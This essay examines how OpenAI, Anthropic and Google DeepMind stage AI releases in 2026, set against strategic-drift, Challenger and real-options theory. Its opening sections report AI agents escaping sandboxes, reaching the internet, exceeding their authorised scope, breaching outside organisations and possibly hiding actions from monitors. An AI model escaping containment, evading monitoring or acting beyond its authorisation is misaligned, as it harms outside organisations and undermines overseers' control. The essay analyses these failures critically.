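On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it went first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking abilities. A few days between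 stages is very little time for OpenAI to learn from the first customers, let alone for society to adapt. Most of the delay came before release, while the model was still inside the company, and most of the lasting restrictions were on what the model would do for the public.

A research model soon got past the new defences, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, moved between its systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restarted training on 1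 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

OpenAI provoked the failures deliberately and repaired them before going on, which looks like learning by small steps working well, although it had already spent weeks strengthening the same defences after July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

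In late September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. Giving up a launch is costly, so the decision is some evidence that OpenAI was not just following demand. The timing weakens this evidence a little, because OpenAI was in the middle of its second pause and a release that week would have been hard to defend whatever the tests had found.

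### Harm before release

The GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face were both errors that OpenAI could contain, but they happened at different points in a model's life. OpenAI had released the update to the public and could withdraw it. The model that did most of the damage in the July attack was a prototype with no outside users, which OpenAI never meant to release. Staged release controls who gets a model, when they get it and which abilities it has, so it did not protect Hugging Face from that prototype.

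OpenAI's 2025 statement shows how the gap arose. OpenAI said some future models might be too risky to release normally, and proposed to test them "in secure, controlled settings". The July agents were in such a setting when they escaped. Careful release can even increase the danger inside the company, because a developer has to turn off a model's safeguards to test what it could do in the wrong hands.

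Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that training and testing are steps too, and that OpenAI need only apply the same discipline to them. OpenAI has largely done so. In August it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and it now asks for evidence of good behaviour throughout training instead of mainly before release. Quinn's logic still applies, but the commitment that matters is now the decision to start a large training run, and smaller runs serve as the trials.

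But two of OpenAI's premises fail in this case. Customers cannot reveal a fault in a model they have never used, so the company depends on its own tests and monitors, which real-world use was supposed to supplement. And society gains no time to adapt to a system it does not know exists, as when Hugging Face found out about the agents by being attacked.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which implies there will be time to act on the warning. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last warning shot we get. If that guess is right, a company cannot count on many more recoverable errors to learn from.

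### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also controls who gets its models, and in one case it went further than OpenAI did with Astra. In the spring of 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find many software vulnerabilities on its own, but judged the model too dangerous for public release. Soon afterwards OpenAI began offering its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to what Altman called "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*).

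OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much a wide release is worth. OpenAI argues that broad use improves safety because more people find more faults. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up most of that information to expose fewer people to the model. OpenAI took a middle course with Astra, releasing it widely but limiting access to its most dangerous abilities. All three approaches can count as staged commitment in Quinn's sense, because each leaves a larger release for later.

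Withholding a model from the public did not make Anthropic's testing safe. Dupré notes that Anthropic and Meta both discovered breaches similar to OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model addressed the risk from testing more directly than any limit on customers could.

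Google DeepMind's latest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, followed a similar pattern. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). If the first customers run into problems, Google will have to choose between fixing the model before giving anyone else access and continuing the launch.

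## Strategic drift: when sensible small steps lose touch with the environment

Releasing a model in stages helps a company only if its managers can learn from each stage. The strategy scholar Gerry Johnson doubted that managers generally can, because they interpret results through shared beliefs they no longer notice. Their company may then keep making small, defensible changes while becoming less and less suited to its customers and competitors. Johnson called this strategic drift.

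### A menswear chain that sold what it bought

Johnson (1988), in *Rethinking incrementalism*, agreed with Quinn that strategy usually develops in small steps but disagreed about why. He drew on a long study of one company, evidently Foster Brothers, the British menswear chain he had studied for his doctoral thesis, *The process of strategic change* (Johnson, 1984). For the thesis he interviewed the chain's managers at length in 1980 and again in 1983, pieced together thirteen years of its strategy from their accounts, and compared the chain with two other firms.

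Like Quinn, Johnson relied on managers' memories for the early years, but he went back after three years and did not choose only among successes.

Johnson's 1992 article for managers describes an unnamed menswear retailer that is very probably the same company. It did well in the 1970s by selling cheap clothes to what its managers called "the working lad's market", while the traditional tailors struggled to adjust. The managers thought of retailing as buying, and one of their sayings was "we sell what we buy". They ordered huge volumes from the Far East at low cost and treated the shops as places to get rid of the stock.

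In the early 1980s rival shops improved and the company's performance suffered badly. Its managers decided to become more fashionable, so they copied clothes from British boutiques, had factories in the Far East make cheaper versions, and sold them below competitors' prices through the usual channels. They did not change the look of the shops, the service or the quality of the clothes. When market research pointed to a problem, they reinterpreted it to fit what they already believed about the trade. They brought in outsiders to make changes, but these people didn't last long.

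Johnson used the word "paradigm" for the core beliefs and assumptions that an organisation's managers share and take for granted. Managers notice and believe signals that fit the paradigm and dismiss others as aberrations. They also draw on it when deciding how to respond. He thought habits, control systems, stories and status symbols protect the paradigm, and that the most powerful managers are usually those most closely identified with it. A market report that casts doubt on the paradigm therefore threatens somebody's position, and may meet political resistance however good the evidence is.

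The paradigm also holds what the company has learned about doing its work well, and the menswear managers' beliefs had made them a lot of money. Outsiders don't always know better, either. At a regional newspaper in the same article, managers assumed that their paid daily "will always be there" and set aside younger colleagues' suggestion that the business was really an advertising medium. Johnson recorded this before the internet took much of newspapers' advertising, so he wasn't judging the assumption with hindsight, but the managers could have gone on being right for years.

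### From drift to upheaval

According to Johnson, managers typically first respond to worsening results by tightening controls and carrying out the existing strategy more strictly. If that fails, they change the strategy, but in a way that fits the paradigm, as the menswear managers did with their cheap copies. They are likely to question the paradigm itself only when this has plainly failed too.

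At first the company's small changes may keep it roughly in line with its market. Drift begins when the market moves further than the paradigm allows the company to follow. It is hard to spot because the company is still changing, and because familiar measures often improve performance for a while, so they seem right. Johnson thought drift could last many years before falling results revealed it. A period of flux follows, in which the company has no clear direction, managers argue about what it should be, and performance may drop further. The company may then go through radical change, often under a new chief executive from outside.

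Companies may also fail at this point. Johnson's 1992 account ends with radical change, but later summaries include both outcomes, and the online note *strategic drift* calls the last phase "transformational change or death". According to the same note, most organisations discover drift about 18 months after it begins. That figure seems too exact for a process that Johnson thought could take many years.

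This account changes the meaning of Quinn's evidence and explains Johnson's warning that managers who say they follow logical incrementalism may not practise it. He thought the idea could be "a rationalization of processes which can be accounted for in quite different ways". He argued that a series of consistent steps needs some guidance, but that shared assumptions can provide it without anyone deliberately directing the steps. The menswear managers could have sincerely told an interviewer that they were testing the fashion market step by step, but they were learning how to sell cheap copies, not whether their customers wanted something else.

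Quinn's remedy of keeping up personal contacts does not fully answer this objection. If managers' own beliefs also filter information, a chief executive with excellent contacts may still dismiss what those contacts say.

Some companies have found a way to avoid strategic drift. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Successful Strategic Transformation* describes firms that changed strategy while performing steadily. In each, one group of senior executives strengthened the existing business while a second, usually younger group looked for its replacement. The second group often anticipated drift. In effect, it worked from rival assumptions, and its members were senior enough that others had to listen.

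### Gradual and abrupt change

If assumptions are as hard to change as Johnson thought, small steps should seldom add up to a new strategy. Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli had already proposed in 1985 that organisations spend long periods in a stable pattern, making only minor adjustments, and then transform themselves in short upheavals. Scholars call this punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Connie Gersick developed the idea in a 1991 review that compared theories of change in fields from group behaviour to biology.

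Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested the model on American makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines that came between mainframes and personal computers. They traced changes in each company's strategy, structure and distribution of power. They defined a transformation as substantial change in all three, and classed it as revolutionary if the changes happened within about two years.

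A large majority of the transformations were revolutionary. Small changes did not accumulate into fundamental ones, which contradicts Quinn. Major changes in the environment and a new chief executive made transformation more likely.

The result is weaker evidence against Quinn's account than it first appears. A company history compiled from published records would show the formal commitment that ends his process happening within a year or two, but might miss the years of trial balloons and quiet persuasion before it. Still, many of the companies must also have made small changes that led nowhere, and Quinn could not have found those in a sample of successes.

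Results differed in other industries. Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, repeated the test in a calmer industry, using 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995. They found that revolutionary and gradual transformation were both common. Hiring a top executive from outside the company made revolutionary transformation more likely, as did a big shift in regulation. Severe falls in performance made any transformation less likely, which fits poorly with Johnson's expectation that bad results would eventually force change. Companies that had changed abruptly did not go on to perform significantly better or worse.

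The computer industry of the mid-1990s was closer to the conditions AI developers face. In *The art of continuous change*, Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) studied how computer firms developed many products at once between 1993 and 1995, as the internet emerged and computing merged with telecommunications. The successful firms changed continuously rather than alternating between calm and upheaval. They gave projects clear priorities but few rules, tried many cheap experiments, and moved from one product to the next at a regular rhythm. This resembles iterative deployment, but a series of successful products can also lead a company steadily in a direction nobody has examined.

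Johnson, Romanelli and Tushman, and Wischnevsky and Damanpour all found that new leaders matter. People who were there at the start still run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If they share a wrong assumption, ordinary shareholders at these companies have too little say to easily bring in someone who doubts it.

### NASA's three ways of working

The NASA study by Heracleous and colleagues also responds to the punctuated model. They call the agency's three ways of operating "alignments", meaning combinations of strategy, skills and culture that suited the conditions of their time.

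- From the 1960s, NASA wrote detailed specifications, paid contractors their costs plus a percentage, and posted its own engineers in their plants.
- From 1993, when the White House told it to build the International Space Station with other countries, it learned to agree common technical standards with foreign space agencies and depend on their work.
- From 2006, it began paying companies such as SpaceX fixed sums for reaching milestones. NASA set the goal and left the method to them.

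They accept that outside events started each shift, such as the budget cuts after the moon landings and the growth of private space companies. The shifts took years and came about through small initiatives.

One of these began in the 1980s, when a young engineer, John Muratore, joined the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Shuttle mission control still ran on the Apollo-era mainframe system, which tended to crash. Muratore and some other recent recruits, who called themselves the Pirates, wanted to replace it with a network of ordinary commercial computers. Their seniors weren't interested, so they borrowed machines from manufacturers for 90 days, the longest the law allowed, and began writing code. About a year later, managers let them set up their system in an empty part of the control room, alongside the mainframe. The new system twice kept running when the mainframe failed.

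In 1992 NASA asked the Pirates to build the control system for the space station. Their work on the shuttle's mission control saved $74 million in development costs and $22 million a year afterwards. NASA went on to use purchased technology for large parts of its missions.

This is evidence against both Johnson's pessimism and the punctuated model. The Pirates challenged the belief among NASA's engineers that only technology invented "inside the fence" was good enough. They succeeded because they started too small to provoke much resistance, and because their system ran beside the old one until people trusted it. Not all of NASA changed so readily. Heracleous and colleagues acknowledge that the agency's commitment to its own heavy rocket may owe as much to sunk costs and politics as to the rocket's merits.

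NASA's case shows that an organisation can transform itself without sudden upheaval. But Romanelli and Tushman claimed only that most transformations happen through such upheaval, and one exception doesn't refute that. One case also can't show how often small steps succeed, or whether NASA would have done better with a single reorganisation in 1975.

NASA is also an unusual organisation, because Congress never closed it even as its share of the federal budget fell from a peak of 4.5 per cent in the 1960s to 1 per cent in 1975 and less than half a per cent by 2021. A company that lost most of its income would probably run out of money before it finished a thirty-year change. Whether a change looks gradual or abrupt also depends on the timescale. An engineer who had spent a career giving orders to contractors may have found the changes of 1993 abrupt, even if they look like part of a slow evolution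 over the whole period. The researchers also came to NASA through workshops on organisational development and wrote some articles with its senior staff, which gave them unusual access and perhaps some sympathy with the way NASA's managers saw their own history.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

One of the best-known examples of small steps ending in disaster comes from the same agency in the same decades. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through.

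Engineers had designed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage the O-rings that sealed them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated, calculated that the ring still had plenty of margin, and kept flying. Damage recurred, and each time they found an explanation and treated the amount they had seen as acceptable. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people who repeatedly depart from their own standard without harm come to treat the departure as the standard.

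On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The next morning would be far colder. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The engineers had struggled to show that cold made the damage worse, partly because they compared only the flights that had suffered damage. The presidential commission on the accident looked at all the flights and found heat damage to the rings in all four launches at 65 degrees or below, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

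Vaughan found that people at NASA had mostly followed the agency's rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to protect the schedule. Her account is more worrying, because a company can dismiss a reckless manager but can't so easily see that its whole staff has grown used to a problem. Critics think she lets the managers off too lightly, and the events of the final evening give them some support. But pressure that night cannot explain why engineers, too, had accepted the damage for four years.

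Challenger is a hard example because the process looked like learning. NASA moved one flight at a time, recovered the boosters from the sea, inspected them and updated its estimates, much like the managers Quinn described. After each flight, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate more than they had thought, when they could also have concluded that they did not understand it. The Pirates ran their experiment beside a working mainframe, but the shuttle had no backup if the O-rings failed during a launch.

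Strategic drift and the normalisation of deviance often look alike, and people inside a company will usually call both adaptation. Asking what has changed helps to tell them apart.

| | What changes | What stays the same | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The company's actions and, where necessary, its assumptions | Its purpose, usually | People act on findings that went against them |
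| Strategic drift | The environment, faster than the company | The shared assumptions | People explain unwelcome findings away |
| Normalisation of deviance | The limit of what people accept | The danger | People relax a limit after a breach that did no harm |

Habit played a small part in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. But the whole episode lasted only weeks, and poor communication between teams explains more of it than habit does.

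### Anthropic at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company that would build powerful models to make them safe. It is less clear how close to the front of the field the company meant to be. In March 2023, it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

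A month later TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic document for investors that described plans for a model ten times more capable than the most powerful then available. The document suggested that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for others to catch up. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude 3 Opus, beat its rivals on most of the common tests. Some people who had followed the company closely objected, because they had understood that it would not push the frontier forward.

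In November 2026 Amodei defended his strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top". It is to show that responsible practices are possible and use the competition for staff and customers to push other companies into copying them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and says that those companies almost always become more interested. He conceded that there is "a real tension here", because the strategy works better for the leading company but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He admitted to many mistakes but judged that the record "validates the overall strategy".

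Anthropic's stated position has moved from trying not to speed up the field to accepting that gaining influence involves doing so. It still believes that a careful company does more good at or near the front than outside the race. Amodei wrote that the theory behind the company "remains the same today", although everything was happening faster. Johnson might have seen this continuity as a warning sign. But a sound belief would also have lasted, so its survival alone doesn't show that Anthropic has drifted.

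In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes the critics' argument that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run a second race, on safety, and that this draws competitors into both. If the best safety practice is still badly inadequate, as he believes, the gains in safety are not worth the race to superintelligence. He also notes that Amodei admits in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent without the lead. He credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage, but finds no explanation of how it would notice that AI could not be built safely, the condition under which Amodei promises to stop.

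Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", meaning that a company can make the risks very small by building carefully. The evaluators, audits and delays that Amodei proposes are all ways to build more carefully. Johnson saw managers under pressure respond similarly, by improving how they carry out a strategy before they question it. Others outside the company want it to reconsider the strategy itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that the Democratic congressman Greg Casar wanted to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and that some safety experts thought Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

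A harsher criticism is that Anthropic has not drifted, because its founders favoured speed from the beginning. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he argued there that OpenAI should scale language models as fast as possible, but not release them immediately, to gain time to make them safe. If so, the belief in getting ahead for the sake of safety is older than Anthropic.

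Anthropic says it has adapted, pointing to the revenue and commercial advantage it gave up and to rivals that followed its example. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei's September call for slower progress was partly a response to recent incidents, and that Sam Altman then promised OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model also shows that it does not explain away every warning. Mowshowitz replies that both companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

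Johnson expected drift to show up in falling results, and Anthropic's results have been very strong. That does not settle this argument, because a company can serve its customers well while it loses touch with the dangers of its product, and then its sales will hide the problem.

Better evidence would be how Anthropic's rivals responded after it moved ahead. The critics would have the stronger case if rivals started training runs earlier or cut safety tests short in response to Claude more often than they copied Anthropic's precautions. Their internal schedules would show this, but outsiders rarely see them. Anthropic's own records from before each major release would also help. If it was managing the tension Amodei describes, it would have written down estimates of how competitors would react and sometimes held a model back because of them. The clearest public example of holding a model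 back for this reason is the decision not to release Claude in 2022. The closest example since is Claude's delay in 2026, although Amodei attributed that delay to the need for better security and alignment.

Anthropic could also say in advance what would make it give up the lead. Amodei's promise to stop depends on a belief that only Anthropic can inspect, and the company has already rewritten the safety framework that was supposed to make such promises concrete. It would be easier to hold Anthropic to a promise tied to a specific test result or type of incident, or to a promise to spend a year in second place. Amodei's footnote suggests that a year in second place would not ruin the strategy.

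The postponed model will provide an early test. Training is due to begin in January. If the security and alignment work is unfinished by then and Anthropic waits, even as a rival takes the lead, it will have let a finding override its wish to lead. If training begins on time whatever the work has shown, the delay will look more like the menswear chain's cheap copies of boutique clothes, a real change that did not alter the belief behind the business.

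## Staged commitment as a real option, and its limits when failure is irreversible

A company that starts small or waits usually gives up something, such as a year's sales or part of its lead over a rival. To judge whether what the company learns is worth that loss, economists treat the staged commitment as a real option, meaning the right, without the obligation, to make, enlarge or abandon an investment once the company knows more.

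### Options on shares and on factories

The term comes from finance. An investor might pay $5 for the right to buy a share at $100 at any time in the next six months. If the share rises to $130, the investor uses the right and ends up $25 better off. If it falls to $60, the investor lets the right expire and loses only the $5. The more the price is likely to swing, the more the right is worth, because its owner gains from a large rise but loses no more than the $5 in a large fall.

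A company has a similar option when it can postpone an investment that it could not later undo. The older advice was to invest whenever the expected returns exceeded the cost. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) explains the shortcomings of this rule and proposes treating investments as options. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version of their model. A firm can spend a fixed, unrecoverable sum on a factory that will make one widget per period forever. It knows today's price, and that the price will rise or fall next period and then stay constant. If the firm waits, it gives up one period's sales but can decide not to build if the price falls. Waiting can therefore be worth more than building now, even when building now would make money on average.

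This firm learns by watching a price, whereas Quinn's executives learned by doing things, such as buying a small film producer. Strategy scholars extended the theory to cover this kind of learning. Bowman and Hurry (1993), in *Strategy Through the Option Lens*, began with the intuition that people try to "keep options open" when they can't foresee the future. They saw strategy as a chain of options, in which each investment gives the company better access to the next. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, quote their claim that this view offers "an economic logic for the behavioral process of incremental resource investment". Quinn had found executives moving in steps and thought this wise, but he had no way to calculate what a step was worth.

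The calculation supports only some of his reasons. It applies to steps a company takes to get better information or avoid over-committing itself, but it gives no value to steps meant to wear down opposition.

### A factory with and without a pilot

In a simple example, a factory costs 100 to build and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 180 or 40. The company can build it at once, or it can first spend 10 on a pilot plant that reveals the factory's value, and then build only if that value is 180. For simplicity, the company ignores interest and cares only about the average result.

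| Choice | Result if the factory is good | Result if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | +80 | −60 | 10 |
| Run a pilot that always reveals the truth | +70 | −10 | 30 |
| Run a pilot that catches a bad factory with probability *d* | +70 | −10 if caught, −70 if missed | 30*d* |

The pilot earns nothing itself, but it triples the average gain because it lets the company avoid building a factory that would lose money. It is worth more when the outcome is less certain. If the factory might be worth 200 or 20, building at once still gains 10 on average, but running the pilot first gains 40.

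The last row of the table covers a pilot that detects a bad factory with probability *d*. The factory is good half the time, which contributes 35 to the average. When it is bad, the company loses 10 if the pilot detects the problem and 70 if it doesn't, which contributes 30*d* − 35. The average is therefore 30*d*, which beats the average of 10 from building at once only when *d* is more than one third. If *d* is zero, the company spends 10 on the pilot and makes the same decision it would have made without it.

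A pilot helps only if the test detects a problem and the managers act on it, so *d* depends on both. Suppose the test catches four bad factories in five, but the managers act on only half of its warnings. Then *d* is 0.4 and the pilot is worth 12, barely more than building blindly. If they act on two warnings in five, it is worth 9.6, and the company would do better without a pilot. OpenAI's small trial of its GPT-4o update had a low *d* because the trial could not detect flattery.

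Competition also reduces the value of a pilot. Suppose that building at once would secure the market, and that a rival has a probability *r* of taking it during the pilot. A perfect pilot is then worth 40(1 − *r*) − 10. If *r* is one in four, the pilot is worth 20, twice as much as building at once. In this example, skipping the pilot is justified only if *r* is greater than one in two. AI companies often argue that they can't accept long delays, but supporting that argument requires estimates of *r* and of what the delay would reveal.

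### Projects that nobody can prove have failed

All these calculations assume that the company will stop when it learns that it should. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that firms usually do. They point out that paying in instalments gives a company flexibility only if it can abandon the project, and a company that never abandons anything has just spread out its payments.

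Someone who owns an option on a share has little difficulty abandoning it, because the market sets a price the owner can't influence and the contract has an expiry date. A company developing a new technology usually has neither. Its own work changes the technology, so a bad result can look like a reason to work harder. A failed test shows only that one team missed one target with a certain budget in a certain time, and more money, another method or different customers might still have brought success. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure" and compare it to the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that no test can prove a scientific hypothesis true.

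It is also hard to identify the moment for deciding whether to continue. They ask whether a drug company that began a research project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to continue it. People in the company will also judge the project differently. A senior executive with twenty projects can drop one without much pain, but that project's manager may lose a career with it and knows less about other uses for the money. At one technology firm, managers told them about a "death row" list of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

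Their remedy is for the company to fix the market, the technical approach, the milestones and the deadline at the start, and to stop the project if it does not meet these terms. They accept that a project stopped for failing at its original aim may have discovered something better. They therefore think real options suit well-defined investments, such as a foreign factory or a licence, better than the development of a technology with many possible uses.

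McGrath and colleagues replied in the same issue that this was much too narrow. Scholars use "real option" in four senses: the part of a firm's market value that comes from future growth, a particular project, a choice open to managers (such as delaying or changing the scale of an investment), and a general way of thinking about strategy. McGrath and colleagues said that Adner and Levinthal had considered only the second. They also argued that companies can be flexible without abandoning anything, and that criteria set at the start reflect only what the company knew then.

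Their practical example is a team at a large company that McGrath advised in spring 2001. The team planned a large, irreversible investment in systems that would use Bluetooth, then a new short-range wireless technology, in public places. She persuaded the team to start with small markets where customers would pay to have an existing problem solved. The company later folded the work into an existing business and closed the separate venture, which was easier because it had sunk less money into it. They also list other ways to end a project, such as replacing its manager, publishing a spending limit, or letting people who did not start it judge it. In one study of Denver airport's troubled baggage system, managers scaled the project back in four steps, only one of which was comparing its value with earlier expectations.

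In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) said their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. Disciplined stopping and open-ended discovery conflict, so a company can't fully have both.

McGrath's side seems closer to the truth for most businesses. If Honda had sent its managers to America with orders to return when the large motorcycles failed, it would never have sold the Super Cub there. But changing direction only limits losses from the old direction. When carrying on at all is dangerous, being free to revise the criteria after a bad result means being free to do what NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. The case for strict rules therefore gets stronger as the possible harm gets harder to undo.

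Evidence that companies invest in stages doesn't settle whether they hold real options, since habit or slow learning would produce the same pattern. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, found in a large sample of patents that drug companies' investments were consistent with options reasoning. Heracleous and colleagues cite Belderbos and others, who found that companies expanding into uncertain foreign markets commit resources gradually, which keeps their growth options more valuable. But Reuer and Leiblein, whom McGrath and her co-authors cite, found that operating internationally had not limited firms' losses as the theory would suggest. Adner and Levinthal propose looking at abandonment instead. A company that treats its projects as options should drop more of them, and drop them earlier, than other companies do.

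Even a perfectly rational manager can get bad news too late for abandoning a project to be worthwhile. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, discusses what he calls rational escalation once costs are sunk. Suppose the company skips the pilot and learns that its factory is the bad kind after spending 70 of the 100. Finishing will cost another 30 and yield 40, so the company should finish, although it should never have started. In this example, the option to abandon is worth nothing once the company has spent 60.

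### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Environmental economists reached much the same idea two decades before Dixit and Pindyck's book on investment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the irreversible development of wild land. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or in ten years. Flooding it now brings a gain of 10 in the first decade. After that, the reservoir is equally likely to bring a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, the loss perhaps arising because the valley held a plant that doctors needed.

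A planner who works with averages will flood the valley now. The later gain averages 10, so flooding now is worth 20, while waiting ten years and then flooding is worth only 10. But if botanists will have finished studying the valley by then, the government can wait for their findings and flood it only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 30, which makes it the better choice. Arrow and Fisher called the difference of 20 between the two values of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action.

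Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who consider only the average of the possible outcomes will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are not averse to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect. The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices and holds less generally when a project can be any size.

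An irreversible project can still be the right choice. Another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the overall advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative even though the value of the information can't. If flooding the valley brought 25 in the first decade instead of 10, flooding it at once would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth 30. The government should then go ahead, despite the chance to learn more.

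### Learning that requires development

The botanists could study the valley without flooding it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, because nobody knows whether a field is worth exploiting until somebody drills. They agree with Freeman that the case for some development is stronger when only development yields the information. But they ask whether development is the only source of the information, and how much of it is necessary, since a few exploratory wells may be enough.

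OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that use reveals what tests miss, which assumes that learning depends on deployment. The argument has some merit, since a model can do things that nobody saw in the weaker model before it.

But some of the most useful lessons of 2026 did not need a stronger model. During the September pause, OpenAI used agents it already had to expose flaws in its sandboxes, and METR and Redwood found other weaknesses by reviewing its monitoring. OpenAI did not need to start the next training run to learn these things, so the argument for waiting applies. Developers can also choose how large a run to start with. In August, OpenAI used smaller runs the way an oil company uses exploratory wells, before it restarted its largest run. This makes sense if the smaller models fail in the same ways as the large one.

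### When the pilot itself can cause the loss

An exploratory well can do harm beyond the money lost on a dry hole. In 2010, one that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven people and spilling millions of barrels of oil. Similarly, OpenAI's July test of what its agents could do led to the break-in at Hugging Face, though the damage was limited. The danger of a pilot reduces the value of staged commitment most when the pilot could cause an irreparable loss.

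Suppose the pilot plant has a small probability *q* of causing an unrecoverable loss, *L*. Its value is now 30*d* − *qL*, ignoring the slight overlap between the two outcomes. If the pilot detects bad factories perfectly (*d* = 1) and *L* is 10,000, a hundred times the cost of the factory, the pilot breaks even with doing nothing when *q* is 0.3 per cent. At any higher risk the company should not run it, even with perfect detection. If the pilot catches only half of the bad factories, it breaks even at 0.15 per cent.

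An ordinary option is attractive because its owner can lose no more than its price. The dangerous pilot no longer has that limit. Its budgeted cost is 10, but its real price also includes a share of the 10,000.

The company also can't easily learn from experience whether the risk is low enough. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that *q* is under 0.3 per cent would therefore take about a thousand pilots without a disaster. The company would have to rely instead on an understanding of how the plant could fail, such as an engineer's analysis.

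Dividing a project into more stages doesn't help unless each stage is safer. If every stage carries an independent 1 per cent risk of an unrecoverable loss, the risk over twenty stages is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20), although no single stage looks reckless.

The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the total depends heavily on how the risk changes from stage to stage. If the company learns enough to halve the risk at every stage, the total stays just under 2 per cent. If the risk instead grows by a tenth at each stage, because the system becomes more powerful faster than the safeguards improve, the total is about 44 per cent. Supporters and critics of iterative deployment disagree largely over which case is closer to the truth, and a record of small, corrected errors is consistent with both. Whether an AI failure could be unrecoverable at all is a separate question.

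### What a firm can lose and what everyone can lose

The company in this example may not count the whole of *L*. If it is worth 1,000, its shareholders can lose at most 1,000, however much others lose. For them the pilot breaks even at a risk of 3 per cent, ten times the break-even risk for the world. At a risk of 1 per cent, the shareholders' expected gain is 20, while the world's expected loss is 70. This can happen without carelessness or greed if people at the company make the calculations their investors expect.

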